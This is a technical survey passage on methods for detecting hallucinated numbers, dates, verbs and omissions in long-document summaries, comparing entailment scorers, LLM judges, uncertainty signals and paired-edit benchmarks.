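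In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) gave an entailment model a whole document and a three-sentence summary. The model put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although the document didn't support one of the summary sentences. When they instead scored every pair of source and summary sentences separately, the highest scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, with the lowest belonging to the unsupported sentence. The simple version of SummaC averages these three scores, giving 0.67. A trained version uses the whole distribution of scores for each summary sentence, because a single extreme score may be noise.

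AlignScore splits the source into larger pieces, chunks of roughly 350 tokens. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the sentence's highest score and averages over sentences. The model was trained on seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase. A 50,000-token report would have about 143 chunks, any of which could wrongly seem to support a false claim. If each chunk had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the claim would pass 76% of the time, compared with 3% if it were checked against only three retrieved passages.

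INFUSE (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini) varies how much of the source it uses as evidence. It ranks the source sentences by entailment score and adds them one at a time until another sentence no longer lowers the probability of "neither" (neither entailment nor contradiction). It then uses the entailment probability at that point as the score. Across seven kinds of summary, INFUSE had an average AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.64 for the simple version of SummaC and 0.59 for a method that averaged over the whole document.

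### Trained fact-checkers and question answering

*MiniCheck* (2024) is based on the observation that one sentence can contain several facts, each of which may depend on several source sentences. To build training data, its developers had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that supported a fact only in combination, and then a document containing all the pairs. They also had it write versions of the document with one of these sentences missing, so that the claim was no longer supported. The best resulting model has 770 million parameters, far fewer than a typical LLM. It scores a claim's support from 0 to 1, with a default threshold of 0.5.

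On ten collections of labelled claims, this model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. The roughly 13,000 checks cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4 at the prices of the time. MiniCheck treats contradiction and missing evidence as one class and does not mark the words that caused a low score. If it flagged the valve sentence, a reviewer would not know whether the number, the verb or something else was wrong. The detector of Liu, He and colleagues labels every token as supported or unsupported, so it can highlight only "41".

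Retraining can adapt a fact-checker to a sector, though the gains may be partly specific to the training data. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained a larger MiniCheck model (7 billion parameters) on artificial financial claims. Accuracy rose from 72% to 87% on test data of the same kind, but only from 69% to 76% and from 59% to 63% on two outside test sets.

Splitting sentences into claims does not clearly improve accuracy. *MiniCheck* tested it with eight fact-checkers and found small changes in both directions, at two to four times the cost. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini found that it improved accuracy on summaries with dense, heavily reworded sentences but reduced it on those that mostly copied the source. Even when it does not improve accuracy, splitting shows which part of a sentence failed the check, which is information needed to audit by error type.

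In a question-answering check, a model writes questions from the summary, such as "How many valves failed?", then answers each from the summary and from the source. Different answers, such as 41 and 14, indicate an error. The method can only catch errors that its questions cover, and it is slow. Bishop and colleagues cite an estimate that checking a standard set of news summaries takes four days on one graphics processor.

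### LLM judges

Current LLMs can take the whole inspection report in one prompt, so an LLM judge does not need a retrieval step. The prompt contains the source and either the whole summary or one of its sentences. *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, checks digests of stored notes this way and requires a one-word verdict, FAITHFUL or UNFAITHFUL. A second prompt tells the judge to search for a fabrication. Other judges also give reasons, error types or the passages they relied on.

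One-word verdicts have no threshold to adjust, but researchers can still get a graded score from a judge. Zhang, Feng and Zhou compared the probabilities that their judges gave to the answers 1 and 0. Zhong and Litman scored each summary by the share of its sentences that a judge considered consistent.

A judge may favour text from its own family of models. Google DeepMind (2024) therefore used three judges from different companies for FACTS Grounding, a test of answers and summaries based on supplied documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept the prompts, which include documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and updated the judges.

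*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) found that a basic LLM judge was competitive with more elaborate detectors on answers based on retrieved documents, although all of them left much room for improvement. Specialised detectors remain in use because they are fast and cheap to run. Vectara, a company that ranks LLMs by how often their summaries hallucinate, uses a trained detector called HHEM. Vectara's newer test set has articles of up to 32,000 tokens.

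| Scorer | Text compared with each claim | Output | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | Single source sentences | Entailment score | Mostly a baseline in research |
| AlignScore | Chunks of about 350 tokens | Support score | Mostly a baseline in research |
| INFUSE | A varying set of source sentences | Entailment score | Mostly a baseline in research |
| MiniCheck | A passage, or up to 32,000 tokens in the 7-billion-parameter version | Support score from 0 to 1 | Research and retraining for particular sectors |
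| Question answering | Passages that answer a question | Matching or different answers | Mostly older research |
| LLM judge | The whole source, if it fits | Verdict, sometimes with reasons and evidence | Research, public rankings and working systems |

### How false alarms accumulate

Averaging the scores can hide a single error, as it does with uncertainty scores. Taking the lowest score avoids this problem, but then one score that is too low can determine the result. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) suggests that averaging works better for its scorer because it removes some of the noise.

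Suppose a summary has 20 correct sentences, and the detector has a 2% chance of flagging each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that it flags none of them is 0.98²⁰, or 0.67. A rule that rejects any summary with a flag would therefore reject 33% of faultless summaries. For n correct items and a false-alarm rate a, the general formula is

share of faultless summaries rejected = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

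Splitting the summary into smaller claims increases the chance of rejecting a faultless one. With 95 claims and the same 2% false-alarm rate, the rule would reject 85% of faultless summaries. To reject only 5% of faultless summaries with 20 sentences, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per sentence. If false alarms cluster in certain summaries, such as those with unusual vocabulary, the rule rejects fewer summaries, but those it rejects have more false flags.

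Real error rates can be much higher than 2%. Zhang, Feng and Zhou compared five open-weight judges with a human annotator, sentence by sentence. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the test set, and the least accurate on up to 29%. These figures combine missed errors and false alarms, but even a judge with a false-alarm rate of 5% would reject 64% of error-free 20-sentence summaries.

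Requiring several judges to agree reduces false alarms. On a test set with about eight sentences per summary, all five judges raised a flag in only 7% of the summaries that humans had labelled faithful. Requiring agreement also lowers recall, because an error passes if even one judge misses it. Another option is to send flagged sentences to a reviewer instead of rejecting the whole summary. At a 2% false-alarm rate per sentence, the reviewer would have to check an average of 0.4 sentences in a correct 20-sentence summary.

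### Where retrieval fails

Some claims depend on evidence from distant parts of the source. Suppose page 12 of the inspection report states that operators must report a leak within 24 hours, and page 60 states that the regulator learned of this leak from the inspectors nine days after it occurred. The claim "The operator broke the reporting rule" is supported only by the two passages together. A detector that scores the claim against each passage separately and keeps the highest score would probably flag it, even though it is correct.

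Summary sentences that combine several source sentences are common. Using word overlap, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini estimated that between 18% and 48% of summary sentences drew on more than one source sentence in the four collections they highlight. For US government reports, the source sentences spanned at least 15 sentences in 64% of these cases, too far for a window of one or two sentences to cover. *MiniCheck* acknowledges that its test collections do not require widely separated evidence, so its accuracy figures don't show how well it handles claims that do.

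Retrieval can also find a passage that is similar but concerns something else. If the report mentions that the operator notified the regulator of a different leak in 2019, that sentence may be the closest match for the summary's claim "The operator notified the regulator" and may give it a high support score. Because the detector keeps the maximum, the low score from the correct passage has no effect. The detector can miss the "41 valves" error in the same way if the report says the operator replaced 41 valves the year before. Detectors can fail even with the right passage. INFUSE gave scores near 1 to some false sentences that differed from the source by only a few words.

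Some test sets cannot reveal this kind of failure. In the collection that Bishop and colleagues built, annotators checked each summary sentence against only the two most similar passages in the article, which a program had chosen by comparing embeddings. If the program missed the relevant passage, the annotators never saw it. Bishop and colleagues also used a second collection, whose annotators had considered the whole article.

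Pronouns cause trouble because the detector checks each sentence in isolation. A source sentence such as "It did not notify them until 12 March" has little in common with a claim about the operator and the regulator, so retrieval may miss it. If the summary says "It failed twice", the detector can't check the sentence without knowing what "it" is. Including more of the surrounding text can help with pronouns in the source, and an LLM can replace those in the summary with names. *MiniCheck* tested such rewriting on seven collections. The rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the collection, but did not improve accuracy. The models were already given the relevant documents, so they could often guess what a pronoun referred to. Rewriting may matter more when the detector first has to find the passage in a long report.

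Claims about the whole document are even harder to check. "The inspectors found no other leaks" may be true even if no passage states it, and confirming it requires checking the entire report. Mujahid and colleagues measured how broad a claim is by its average similarity to all source sentences. Most detectors gave broader claims lower scores for court judgments and, less strongly, for science-fiction stories. Many gave them higher scores for collections of scientific papers, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point.

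In the same study, widening the window from no surrounding sentences to two on each side raised AlignScore's average for the court summaries from 0.36 to 0.64, but barely changed SummaC's scores. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of AlignScore's increase came from finding real evidence. Another concern is that MiniCheck's average for expert-written summaries of the stories was at most 0.19, so with the default threshold of 0.5 it would have flagged most of the sentences.

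A detector given the full document needs no retrieval step, but its model may still fail to use distant evidence. In a separate test, Liu, He and colleagues had their model predict a hidden word that also appeared earlier in the text. It did so reliably when the two occurrences were up to about 2,000 tokens apart but struggled beyond 4,000, although it accepts inputs of 32,000 tokens.

Some newer systems combine local and global checks. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) checks each claim against separate chunks, then runs a global check. It labels the claim supported, contradicted or baseless and gives the relevant source sentences for the first two. For long stories, *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) focuses on the relationships between characters, which may develop over many chapters.

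### Finding omissions

All of these detectors check only what the summary contains, so they miss omissions. A summary with just one true sentence would get a perfect score. Deleting content can even raise the score. In the example from Laban and colleagues, removing the unsupported sentence raises the score from 0.67 to 0.985, and removing a correct but low-scoring safety recommendation would also raise it. The judge prompt in *MEMOIR* explicitly describes the task as "not a completeness check".

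The reverse check goes from the source to the summary. A person or program lists the key facts in the source, f₁ to f_q, and a detector looks for each one in the summary. If vᵢ is 1 when the summary contains fact fᵢ and 0 otherwise, the share included is

inclusion = (1/q) Σ vᵢ

The facts can also have weights, so that a missing safety recommendation counts for more than a missing date. Question-answering systems can detect omissions too, using questions written from the source. If the summary doesn't answer "What did the inspectors recommend?", the recommendation is probably missing. Laban and colleagues describe one system that writes questions from the source and another, QuestEval, that writes them from both texts.

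The check has to mark each listed fact as correct, wrong or absent from the summary, because an inclusion score alone doesn't separate hallucinations from omissions. Suppose the list for the inspection report contains the number of failed valves, the date of the leak, the failure to notify the regulator, the lack of an established cause and the safety recommendation. The summary supports none of the five, so its inclusion score is 0. But it contains hallucinations about the first four, which it gets wrong, and an omission for the recommendation, which it doesn't mention.

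The hardest part is choosing the key facts. A 19-sentence summary has to leave out most of a 2,400-sentence report, and most of these omissions are not errors. An LLM can draft the list of key facts, but it may overlook the same ones as the model that wrote the summary. A fixed list of categories for each kind of document, such as findings, deadlines and recommendations for an inspection report, is more predictable but will miss important facts outside those categories.

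### Matching numbers and dates

Numbers and dates can also be checked more simply, without a language model. A program extracts every number and date from both texts, converts them to a standard form and flags any value in the summary that does not appear in the source. Standardising turns "fourteen" into 14, "1.4 million" into 1,400,000, and "3 March 2026" and "2026-03-03" into the same date. It also converts units, so that 2 tonnes matches 2,000 kilograms. Some formats are ambiguous, such as 03/05, which means 3 May in Britain and 5 March in the United States.

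Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini discuss a summary stating that a pilots' strike at Lufthansa could lead to the cancellation of "more than 1,000 flights". The source article mentions 100,000 passengers, 5,400 pilots and 60 cancelled flights, but no figure of 1,000, so an exact-match check would flag the claim. It would also flag a claim of 41 failed valves if 41 appeared nowhere in the inspection report.

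Rounding and arithmetic cause false alarms. If 14 of 212 valves (6.6%) failed, a summary can correctly say "about 7% of valves failed" or "198 valves passed" even if neither figure appears in the source. The program could accept sums, differences and ratios of source numbers, but a report with 300 different numbers has 44,850 pairs, and their sums alone would match many wrong figures by chance.

The opposite failure is a wrong number that passes because the source uses it for something else. "212 valves failed" passes because 212 is the total number of valves. The longer the source, the more often this happens. If a report contains 60 of the 90 two-digit numbers, a wrong two-digit number chosen at random has a two-in-three chance of passing. Matching units as well as values catches some of these errors, such as the $250 million that came from 250 kilograms of cocaine, but it misses "212 valves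 failed" because both numbers count valves.

A stricter program can retrieve every source sentence that contains the number and use an entailment model or LLM judge to check what the number refers to. This catches "212 valves failed" if the model interprets the sentence correctly. Number and date matching still can't check claims such as "The operator notified the regulator", which contains neither.

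## Experiments on the writing model's own uncertainty

Researchers test an uncertainty signal by having a model write text, labelling the errors and checking whether they score higher than the correct parts. Most of these tests use answers to questions or text that a model writes from memory. Of five comparisons from 2025 and 2026, only two include summaries, and neither covers long documents. Pawar and colleagues had models summarise one-page financial texts. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 datasets, including news articles with one-sentence summaries. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) uses biographies that ChatGPT wrote from memory, and Obeso and colleagues and Bouchard and colleagues also had models write without a source.

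| Study | Text with labelled errors | Source given to the writing model | Who labelled, and what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawar and colleagues | Summaries, answers, amounts on cheques | About 500 words for the summaries; long documents for 30 sets of questions | GPT-4.1, whole summaries |
| Li and colleagues | One-sentence summaries and many other tasks | News articles for the summaries | GPT-4o-mini, whole outputs |
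| Yeh and colleagues | Biographies | None | GPT-4o with manual correction, words and short phrases |
| Obeso and colleagues | Long factual answers, trivia, mathematics | None | Claude with web search, mainly names, numbers and dates |
| Bouchard and colleagues | Biographies and factual descriptions | None | Gemini 2.5 Flash with Wikipedia, claims and sentences |

Good results on biographies are only weak evidence that a model's uncertainty will reveal errors in summaries. A model writing a biography from memory may not have learned the person's birth year, and its probabilities may then spread over several years. A summariser has the right figure in its prompt and goes wrong by misreading it or confusing it with another.

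### Semantic entropy on financial summaries

Pawar and colleagues compared 13 methods on seven datasets with four models, Llama 3.3 70B and three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini). The models normally wrote ten outputs per prompt. For the summaries, an LLM wrote 200 fictional financial texts, most with deliberate traps. Some texts mention three banks with similar names, some contain figures as close as 3.2% and 3.7%, and some put a "not" in a subordinate clause, where it is easy to miss.

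GPT-4.1 then compared each summary twice with its source and a list of key facts, and a summary counted as hallucinated if either judgement found an error. This rule misses fewer errors than a single judgement, but it also wrongly flags more faultless summaries. If each judgement wrongly flagged 10% of faultless summaries, and the two were independent, the rule would flag 19%. The judge also recorded which of ten error types it had found, but the study gives no results by type, so we can't tell whether the signals caught more wrong numbers than flipped negations.

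The final set had 171 summaries with valid labels. In 99% of the hallucinated cases, all ten outputs fell into one meaning cluster, so standard semantic entropy was zero. Its AUROC with GPT-5.4 was 0.492, about the same as guessing. (If every summary scores zero, every comparison is a tie, and ties count as half.)

Von Neumann entropy did much better on the same GPT-5.4 outputs, with an AUROC of 0.750. It uses all the pairwise similarities between the ten outputs instead of sorting them into clusters. Suppose that every pair in one set of ten summaries has a similarity of 0.97, and every pair in another set of ten has a similarity of 0.99. At the study's threshold of 0.90, each set forms a single cluster and has zero semantic entropy, but their Von Neumann entropies are about 0.18 and 0.07 nats.

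The 0.750 is an average over five subsets of the data. The next table pools all the summaries instead, which lowers the figure to 0.722. The "top-k score" is the study's combination of token entropy and variation in log-probability. The last column gives results for a classifier trained on both kinds of signal.

| Model | Standard semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | Top-k score | CoCoA (whole-output version) | Trained classifier |
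|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, first run | 0.504 | 0.473 | 0.610 | 0.511 | 0.548 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, second run | 0.500 | 0.442 | 0.309 | 0.327 | 0.520 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.487 | 0.306 | 0.416 | 0.325 | 0.523 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.440 | 0.521 | 0.491 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.492 | 0.722 | 0.562 | 0.679 | 0.522 |

Von Neumann entropy performed well with only one model. With Llama its AUROC was 0.306, meaning the outputs were usually more similar to each other for hallucinated summaries than for faithful ones. The top-k score's AUROC fell from 0.610 to 0.309 when the researchers generated new outputs with the same model. Reversing the score would turn 0.309 into 0.691, but a user would have to know beforehand whether to reverse it. The tables don't give the number of hallucinated summaries in each run, so some of these differences may be noise from small samples.

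Raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% also made little difference to recall on the financial summaries, though it greatly increased recall on several of the other datasets.

Part of the problem may be that each method gave the whole summary a single score, and one doubtful figure barely changes that score. The study did not test scores for separate claims.

### Did the ten summaries really agree?

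Pawar and colleagues attribute the weak results to errors that the models repeated consistently and confidently. But summaries can fall into a single embedding cluster even when their figures differ. Two summaries that give a fine as $14.2 billion and $14.8 billion can easily have a similarity above 0.90, and clustering would then miss the disagreement.

The cheque results in the same study suggest that this happens. The models read handwritten amounts, so their outputs contained little else. A misread digit changed the answer but hardly changed its embedding. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500 on the cheques, while Von Neumann entropy had 0.774. The variation in the outputs must have been related to the errors, even though the clusters didn't help detect them.

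The GPT-5.4 result on summaries supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Summaries vary in wording and in what they include, and may vary more in both when the source is confusing. Von Neumann entropy could pick up this variation even if all ten summaries repeated the same wrong figure.

There is also some evidence that the threshold was not simply too loose. With GPT-4.1-mini, none of the four versions of semantic entropy, including Von Neumann entropy, had an AUROC above 0.508 at any of the five thresholds tested between 0.80 and 0.98. However, even 0.98 may be too loose to distinguish two long texts that differ in one digit.

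Pawar and colleagues report no direct test of how often the models repeated the same error, such as extracting the figures from all ten summaries and counting how often they differ, or comparing the claims with an entailment model. The 99% therefore shows only that semantic entropy with these embeddings fails on such summaries.

### Wrong years and alternative tokens

Token probabilities can help detect hallucinations that clustering misses. Among cases with only one cluster, the median top-k score was higher for hallucinated cases than for correct ones in six of the seven datasets. But the scores overlapped heavily, with 21% to 56% of the hallucinated cases, depending on the dataset, scoring below the median correct case.

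In one example, from a set of finance and law questions that the models answered from memory, the expected answer was 15 December 2022, and the model's answer differed only in giving the year as 2021. The embeddings of the two answers would be almost the same, but the model may have given 2022 a substantial probability at the token where it chose 2021. Users can see this only if the API returns the alternative tokens and their probabilities.

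On these questions, increasing the number of returned candidates from one to three raised the AUROC of the top-k score from 0.621 to 0.721 and the average AUROC of the trained classifiers from 0.634 to 0.741. Going from three to five added little.

On the financial summaries, the top-k score also improved, from 0.530 with one candidate to 0.619 with five, but the trained classifiers fell from 0.597 to 0.556. The top-k improvement comes from the first GPT-4.1-mini run, where the score had a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.70, and it reversed direction in the second run. Access to more candidates is promising for detecting wrong years and amounts, but these summaries don't establish how much it helps.

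Training a classifier on labelled errors helped on most of the other datasets. Across 26 combinations of dataset and model, the classifiers that always used both kinds of signal had the best AUROC or tied for it in 11, and came within 0.05 of it in 20. On SQuAD's reading questions, however, the most informative feature was answer length. Correct answers there are short phrases copied from a passage, so a long answer is suspicious. A classifier that learned this rule would be of little use on summaries.

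### Names, numbers and dates in biographies

Yeh and colleagues looked for errors in individual words and short phrases, in a study they later retitled *HalluEntity*. Their collection contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 of these items, of which 15% are wrong. They call each item an "entity", even words such as "is" and "the".

In this test, ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but the token probabilities came from running them through 17 other models, all with available weights. The results show whether a second model assigns low probability to the errors, which isn't strictly a measure of the writing model's own uncertainty.

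The experiments compared five scores. The first two are the token's negative log-probability and the token entropy. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) compares alternative tokens that keep the meaning with those that contradict it. SAR gives a token more weight if removing it changes the sentence's embedding. The Focus method scores only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is and carries over uncertainty from earlier tokens. The results below are for Llama 3 8B. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall, and guessing would give 0.15 here. The last two columns use the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

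| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.57 | 0.17 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 17% | 86% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 38% | 66% |

An average biography has 120 items, about 18 of them wrong. At these thresholds, entropy would catch about 15 errors but raise about 75 false flags, while Focus would catch about 12 errors and raise about 19 false flags. The reading model mattered much less than the score. Across the 17 models, the AUROC of Focus ranged only from 0.74 to 0.79, and larger models were rarely much better. All five scores did poorly on biographies with few errors, where the best F1 score was around 0.2, which is a concern for summaries because most of their statements are correct.

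Of the kinds of word Yeh and colleagues report, numbers were wrong most often, at 36%. The rate was 34% for common nouns, 31% for proper nouns and 12% for prepositions. Names of people were wrong only 13% of the time, probably because the prompt had already supplied the main person's name.

The scores also failed on different kinds of words. Focus missed few wrong names and numbers but flagged many correct ones. It missed more errors in verbs, auxiliaries and adverbs because it gives a score of zero to any token it doesn't treat as a keyword. In the inspection summary, it would be more likely to flag "41" than "notified". SAR missed many wrong names because it treats a word as unimportant when removing it hardly changes the sentence's embedding, as happens with "Santa" or "Cruz" in a sentence about Santa Cruz.

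Errors were also more common late in a sentence: 9% of the first six words were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. But log-probability raised more false alarms at the start of a sentence and missed more errors towards the end.

### What a probe trained on entities leaves out

Obeso and colleagues' probes, which read a model's hidden activations, did considerably better than probability-based scores. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, with recall at a 10% false-alarm rate in brackets. Training the stronger probe also involves training small additions to the model's layers.

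| Signal | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 (30%) | 0.64 (24%) | 0.81 (50%) |
| Token entropy | 0.71 (30%) | 0.65 (24%) | 0.84 (55%) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 (39%) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.81 (55%) |
| Simple probe | 0.87 (65%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.95 (86%) |
| Stronger probe | 0.90 (72%) | 0.91 (71%) | 0.98 (95%) |

To apply semantic entropy to long answers, the researchers cut the text just before each name, number or date, had the model continue it ten times, and clustered the continuations. This avoids comparing whole texts that cover different facts, but semantic entropy still found fewer than 40% of the errors at that false-alarm rate.

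Every signal did worse on long text than on trivia. This may be partly because the trivia set kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five tries or wrongly in all five. Removing the borderline cases makes correct and wrong answers easier to separate. When the model was asked whether a sentence in its own answer contained a hallucination, its AUROC dropped similarly, from 0.81–0.89 on trivia to 0.58–0.68 on long text.

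Obeso and colleagues also compared the probes' AUROC across entity types in the long answers of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, where dates, people and organisations were the most common types. They describe the AUROC as "broadly similar" across all types with at least 200 examples, but show the values only in a chart. The probes therefore had no obvious weakness on dates or numbers, at least in text the model wrote from memory.

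This comparison doesn't cover verbs, negations or causes. In training, each token outside a marked item counted as correct, so the probe learned to give a low score to any false verb that the labelling system hadn't marked. The test also scores only the marked items. Suppose the labels for the inspection summary marked "41" and "3 May" but not "notified the regulator" or "caused by the new pump". A probe that flagged the number and the date would have a recall of 100%, despite finding only two of the four hallucinations.

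The labelling system did mark some longer phrases, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson", which includes a negation and a cause. But half of the marked items were no more than five tokens long, and the study gives no separate results for errors in phrases like this. The probe's 72% recall was therefore measured mostly on short, entity-like items, and its recall on non-entity content is unknown.

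A 10% false-alarm rate is high even for names and numbers, because a summary with 60 correct names, numbers and dates would get about six false flags. Obeso and colleagues themselves consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use.

### Scores for whole claims

Scoring claims instead of entities also tests verbs and causes. Bouchard and colleagues scored claims in biographies and in descriptions of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models each wrote the texts, along with ten further versions of each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the texts into claims and compared each claim with the Wikipedia article on the subject.

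The simplest method, which averages how strongly the other versions entail the claim, had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 on the biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the other texts. Methods that turned each claim into a question did worse, at 0.56 to 0.65. Whole sentences were harder to score than claims, and the best method for each model and dataset reached only 0.57 to 0.72. A sentence often mixes true and false claims, so the ten other versions may support most of it while contradicting one detail.

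How finely a system splits the text also affects the result. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) describes splitting text twice because the first pass often left more than one claim in a sentence. But very small claims make poor questions. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Farquhar and colleagues got better results with the question method because they used pieces of text that contained several claims.

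Deleting low-scoring claims also removes many correct ones. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the claims from the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. At those rates, deleting 50 of every 100 claims would remove about 27 correct claims and 23 errors, leaving about 45 correct claims and five errors.

These results show that when a model writes from memory, agreement between versions helps indicate whether a claim is correct. None of them separates wrong numbers from wrong verbs or causes.

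### How the measure and the threshold change the ranking

On the medical answers in the probe study, semantic entropy had the lowest AUROC of the three signals that need no training (0.60, compared with 0.64 and 0.65), but it found the most errors at a 10% false-alarm rate (26%, compared with 24% for each of the others). AUROC also covers thresholds that flag half of all correct items, which few reviewers could use.

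Which score works best can also depend on the permitted false-alarm rate. On ambiguous questions, Pawar and colleagues found that the top-k score had the highest recall at false-alarm rates between 1% and 3%, while CoCoA did better at higher rates. An organisation that checks thousands of summaries with a small staff might choose top-k, and one that can review more flags might choose CoCoA.

In the biography study, how CCP compares with log-probability depends on the measure. Both had an AUROC of 0.57, but CCP had the higher AUPRC, 0.25 compared with 0.17. CCP's best F1 score was lower, 0.26 compared with 0.29, and at the threshold that produced it, CCP flagged every item, which it did with 16 of the 17 models. Yeh and colleagues chose the thresholds using the correct labels, so these F1 scores are the best case. On new text, where the labels are unknown, a threshold chosen earlier would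 usually do somewhat worse.

Some users want a score they can read as a probability. Expected calibration error measures how well a score meets this need, as the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of correct claims. If a method gives 100 claims a confidence of 20% and 80 of them are correct, the gap is 0.6. Bouchard and colleagues tested PageRank, which ranks a claim by its links to the different versions of the text. It was among the best methods by AUROC for some models, but its calibration error was always above 0.6. Such a score can put claims in a useful order for review even though its values are badly wrong as probabilities.

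The best score for a whole text depends on what the researchers want to predict. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, using the lowest claim score instead of the mean reduced the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17. But their measure of accuracy, the share of correct claims, is also an average, so the comparison favours the mean.

With few examples, the averaging method can change which detector ranks first. Pawar and colleagues had only 30 sets of questions about long documents. When they averaged the AUROCs of five subsets, one of their trained classifiers led with 0.731. When they pooled the same predictions, that classifier fell to 0.688 and CoCoA led with 0.728. The confidence interval for CoCoA ran from 0.53 to 0.92, so neither ranking is reliable.

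*OpenHalDet* removes some of these differences by testing 16 detectors with the same prompts, labels and measures. Li and colleagues still found that the ranking depended on the task and on the model that wrote the text. At their best, methods with access to internal states scored higher than the others, but they did not do so consistently. Each label covers a whole output, so a one-sentence summary is labeled hallucinated whether its error is in a date, a name or a verb.

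Sampling settings can matter as much as the method. On ambiguous questions, the trained classifiers of Pawar and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.461 at 1.2, where outputs are more random. On questions that required several Wikipedia paragraphs, they did better at the higher temperature, scoring 0.706 compared with 0.634 at the lower one. A threshold chosen for one model, temperature and kind of document may therefore not suit another. The top-k score and CoCoA need no labelled training data, but an organisation still needs its own labelled summaries to set their thresholds.

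## Experiments that change one number, date or negation

When a label covers a whole summary, it is hard to tell whether a detector reacted to a wrong date, a wrong verb or just an unusual phrase. Paired tests avoid this problem. Researchers take a correct summary, change one thing in it and score both versions against the same source. Nothing else differs, so the edit must be the reason for any change in score. (LLM judges can also vary between runs on identical text, so they may need several runs per version.)

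Harmful edits make a statement false, and they test for missed errors. Harmless edits keep it true, and they test for false alarms. The inspection report could supply pairs like these:

| Correct sentence | Harmful edit | Harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 212 valves failed | 41 of 212 valves failed | Fourteen of 212 valves failed |
| Inspectors found a leak on 3 March | Inspectors found a leak on 3 May | On 3 March, inspectors found a leak |
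| The operator did not notify the regulator | The operator notified the regulator | The operator failed to notify the regulator |

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a test kit for LLM judges, uses both harmful edits, which reverse the meaning of a text, and harmless ones, which change its layout, wording or length. A detector that flagged any change of wording would get a perfect score on the harmful edits, and only the harmless ones would reveal its false positives.

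### Single errors in news summaries

Ma and colleagues built BUMP, an early collection of this kind, from 200 news articles and their summaries. Crowd workers wrote 889 edited summaries, each with one new error. They had to produce a given type of error in 693 of these and could choose the type in the other 196.

The study scored 12 automatic measures on consistency and AUROC. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the edited summary gets the lower support score. AUROC compares every edited summary with every correct one, including those about other articles. Suppose a detector gives three correct summaries scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives their edited versions 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Consistency is 100%, but the edited summary scores lower in only six of the nine comparisons, so AUROC is 0.67. If the detector flagged every score below 0.4, it would flag one of the three edited summaries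 and one of the three correct ones.

BARTScore, which uses the probability a summarisation model assigns to the summary, showed the same pattern. QAFactEval, a question-answering check, had lower consistency but a higher AUROC. The table covers the 693 pairs with a prescribed type.

| Error type | BARTScore consistency | BARTScore AUROC | QAFactEval consistency | QAFactEval AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
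| Verb, reusing information from the article | 97% | 0.61 | 79% | 0.67 |
| Verb, with new information | 95% | 0.58 | 87% | 0.74 |
| Entity or quantity, reused | 93% | 0.64 | 91% | 0.78 |
| Entity or quantity, new | 97% | 0.64 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Time or place, reused | 85% | 0.55 | 82% | 0.71 |
| Time or place, new | 86% | 0.57 | 86% | 0.74 |
| Pronoun or other reference | 87% | 0.60 | 70% | 0.58 |
| All | 92% | 0.60 | 84% | 0.72 |

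BUMP has no separate error type for negation, and it groups quantities with entities and dates with places, so its results can't show how well a detector handles a changed digit or a lost "not". They do show that small changes to a verb can be hard to detect. When one worker changed "has signed" to "is considering signing" in a summary about a footballer's contract, only eight of the 12 measures scored the edited version lower. All 12 did when another worker changed "urged" to "discouraged" in the same summary.

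### SummEdits and its successor

In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) first tested models on 25 swapped dates, 25 swapped numbers and 25 negated sentences. Averaged over several prompts, GPT-4 caught 75% of the dates, 84% of the numbers and 82% of the negations. SummaC, a specialised detector, caught all 75 errors. The researchers suspected that specialised detectors had become too closely fitted to such simple errors, so they built a harder collection, SummEdits.

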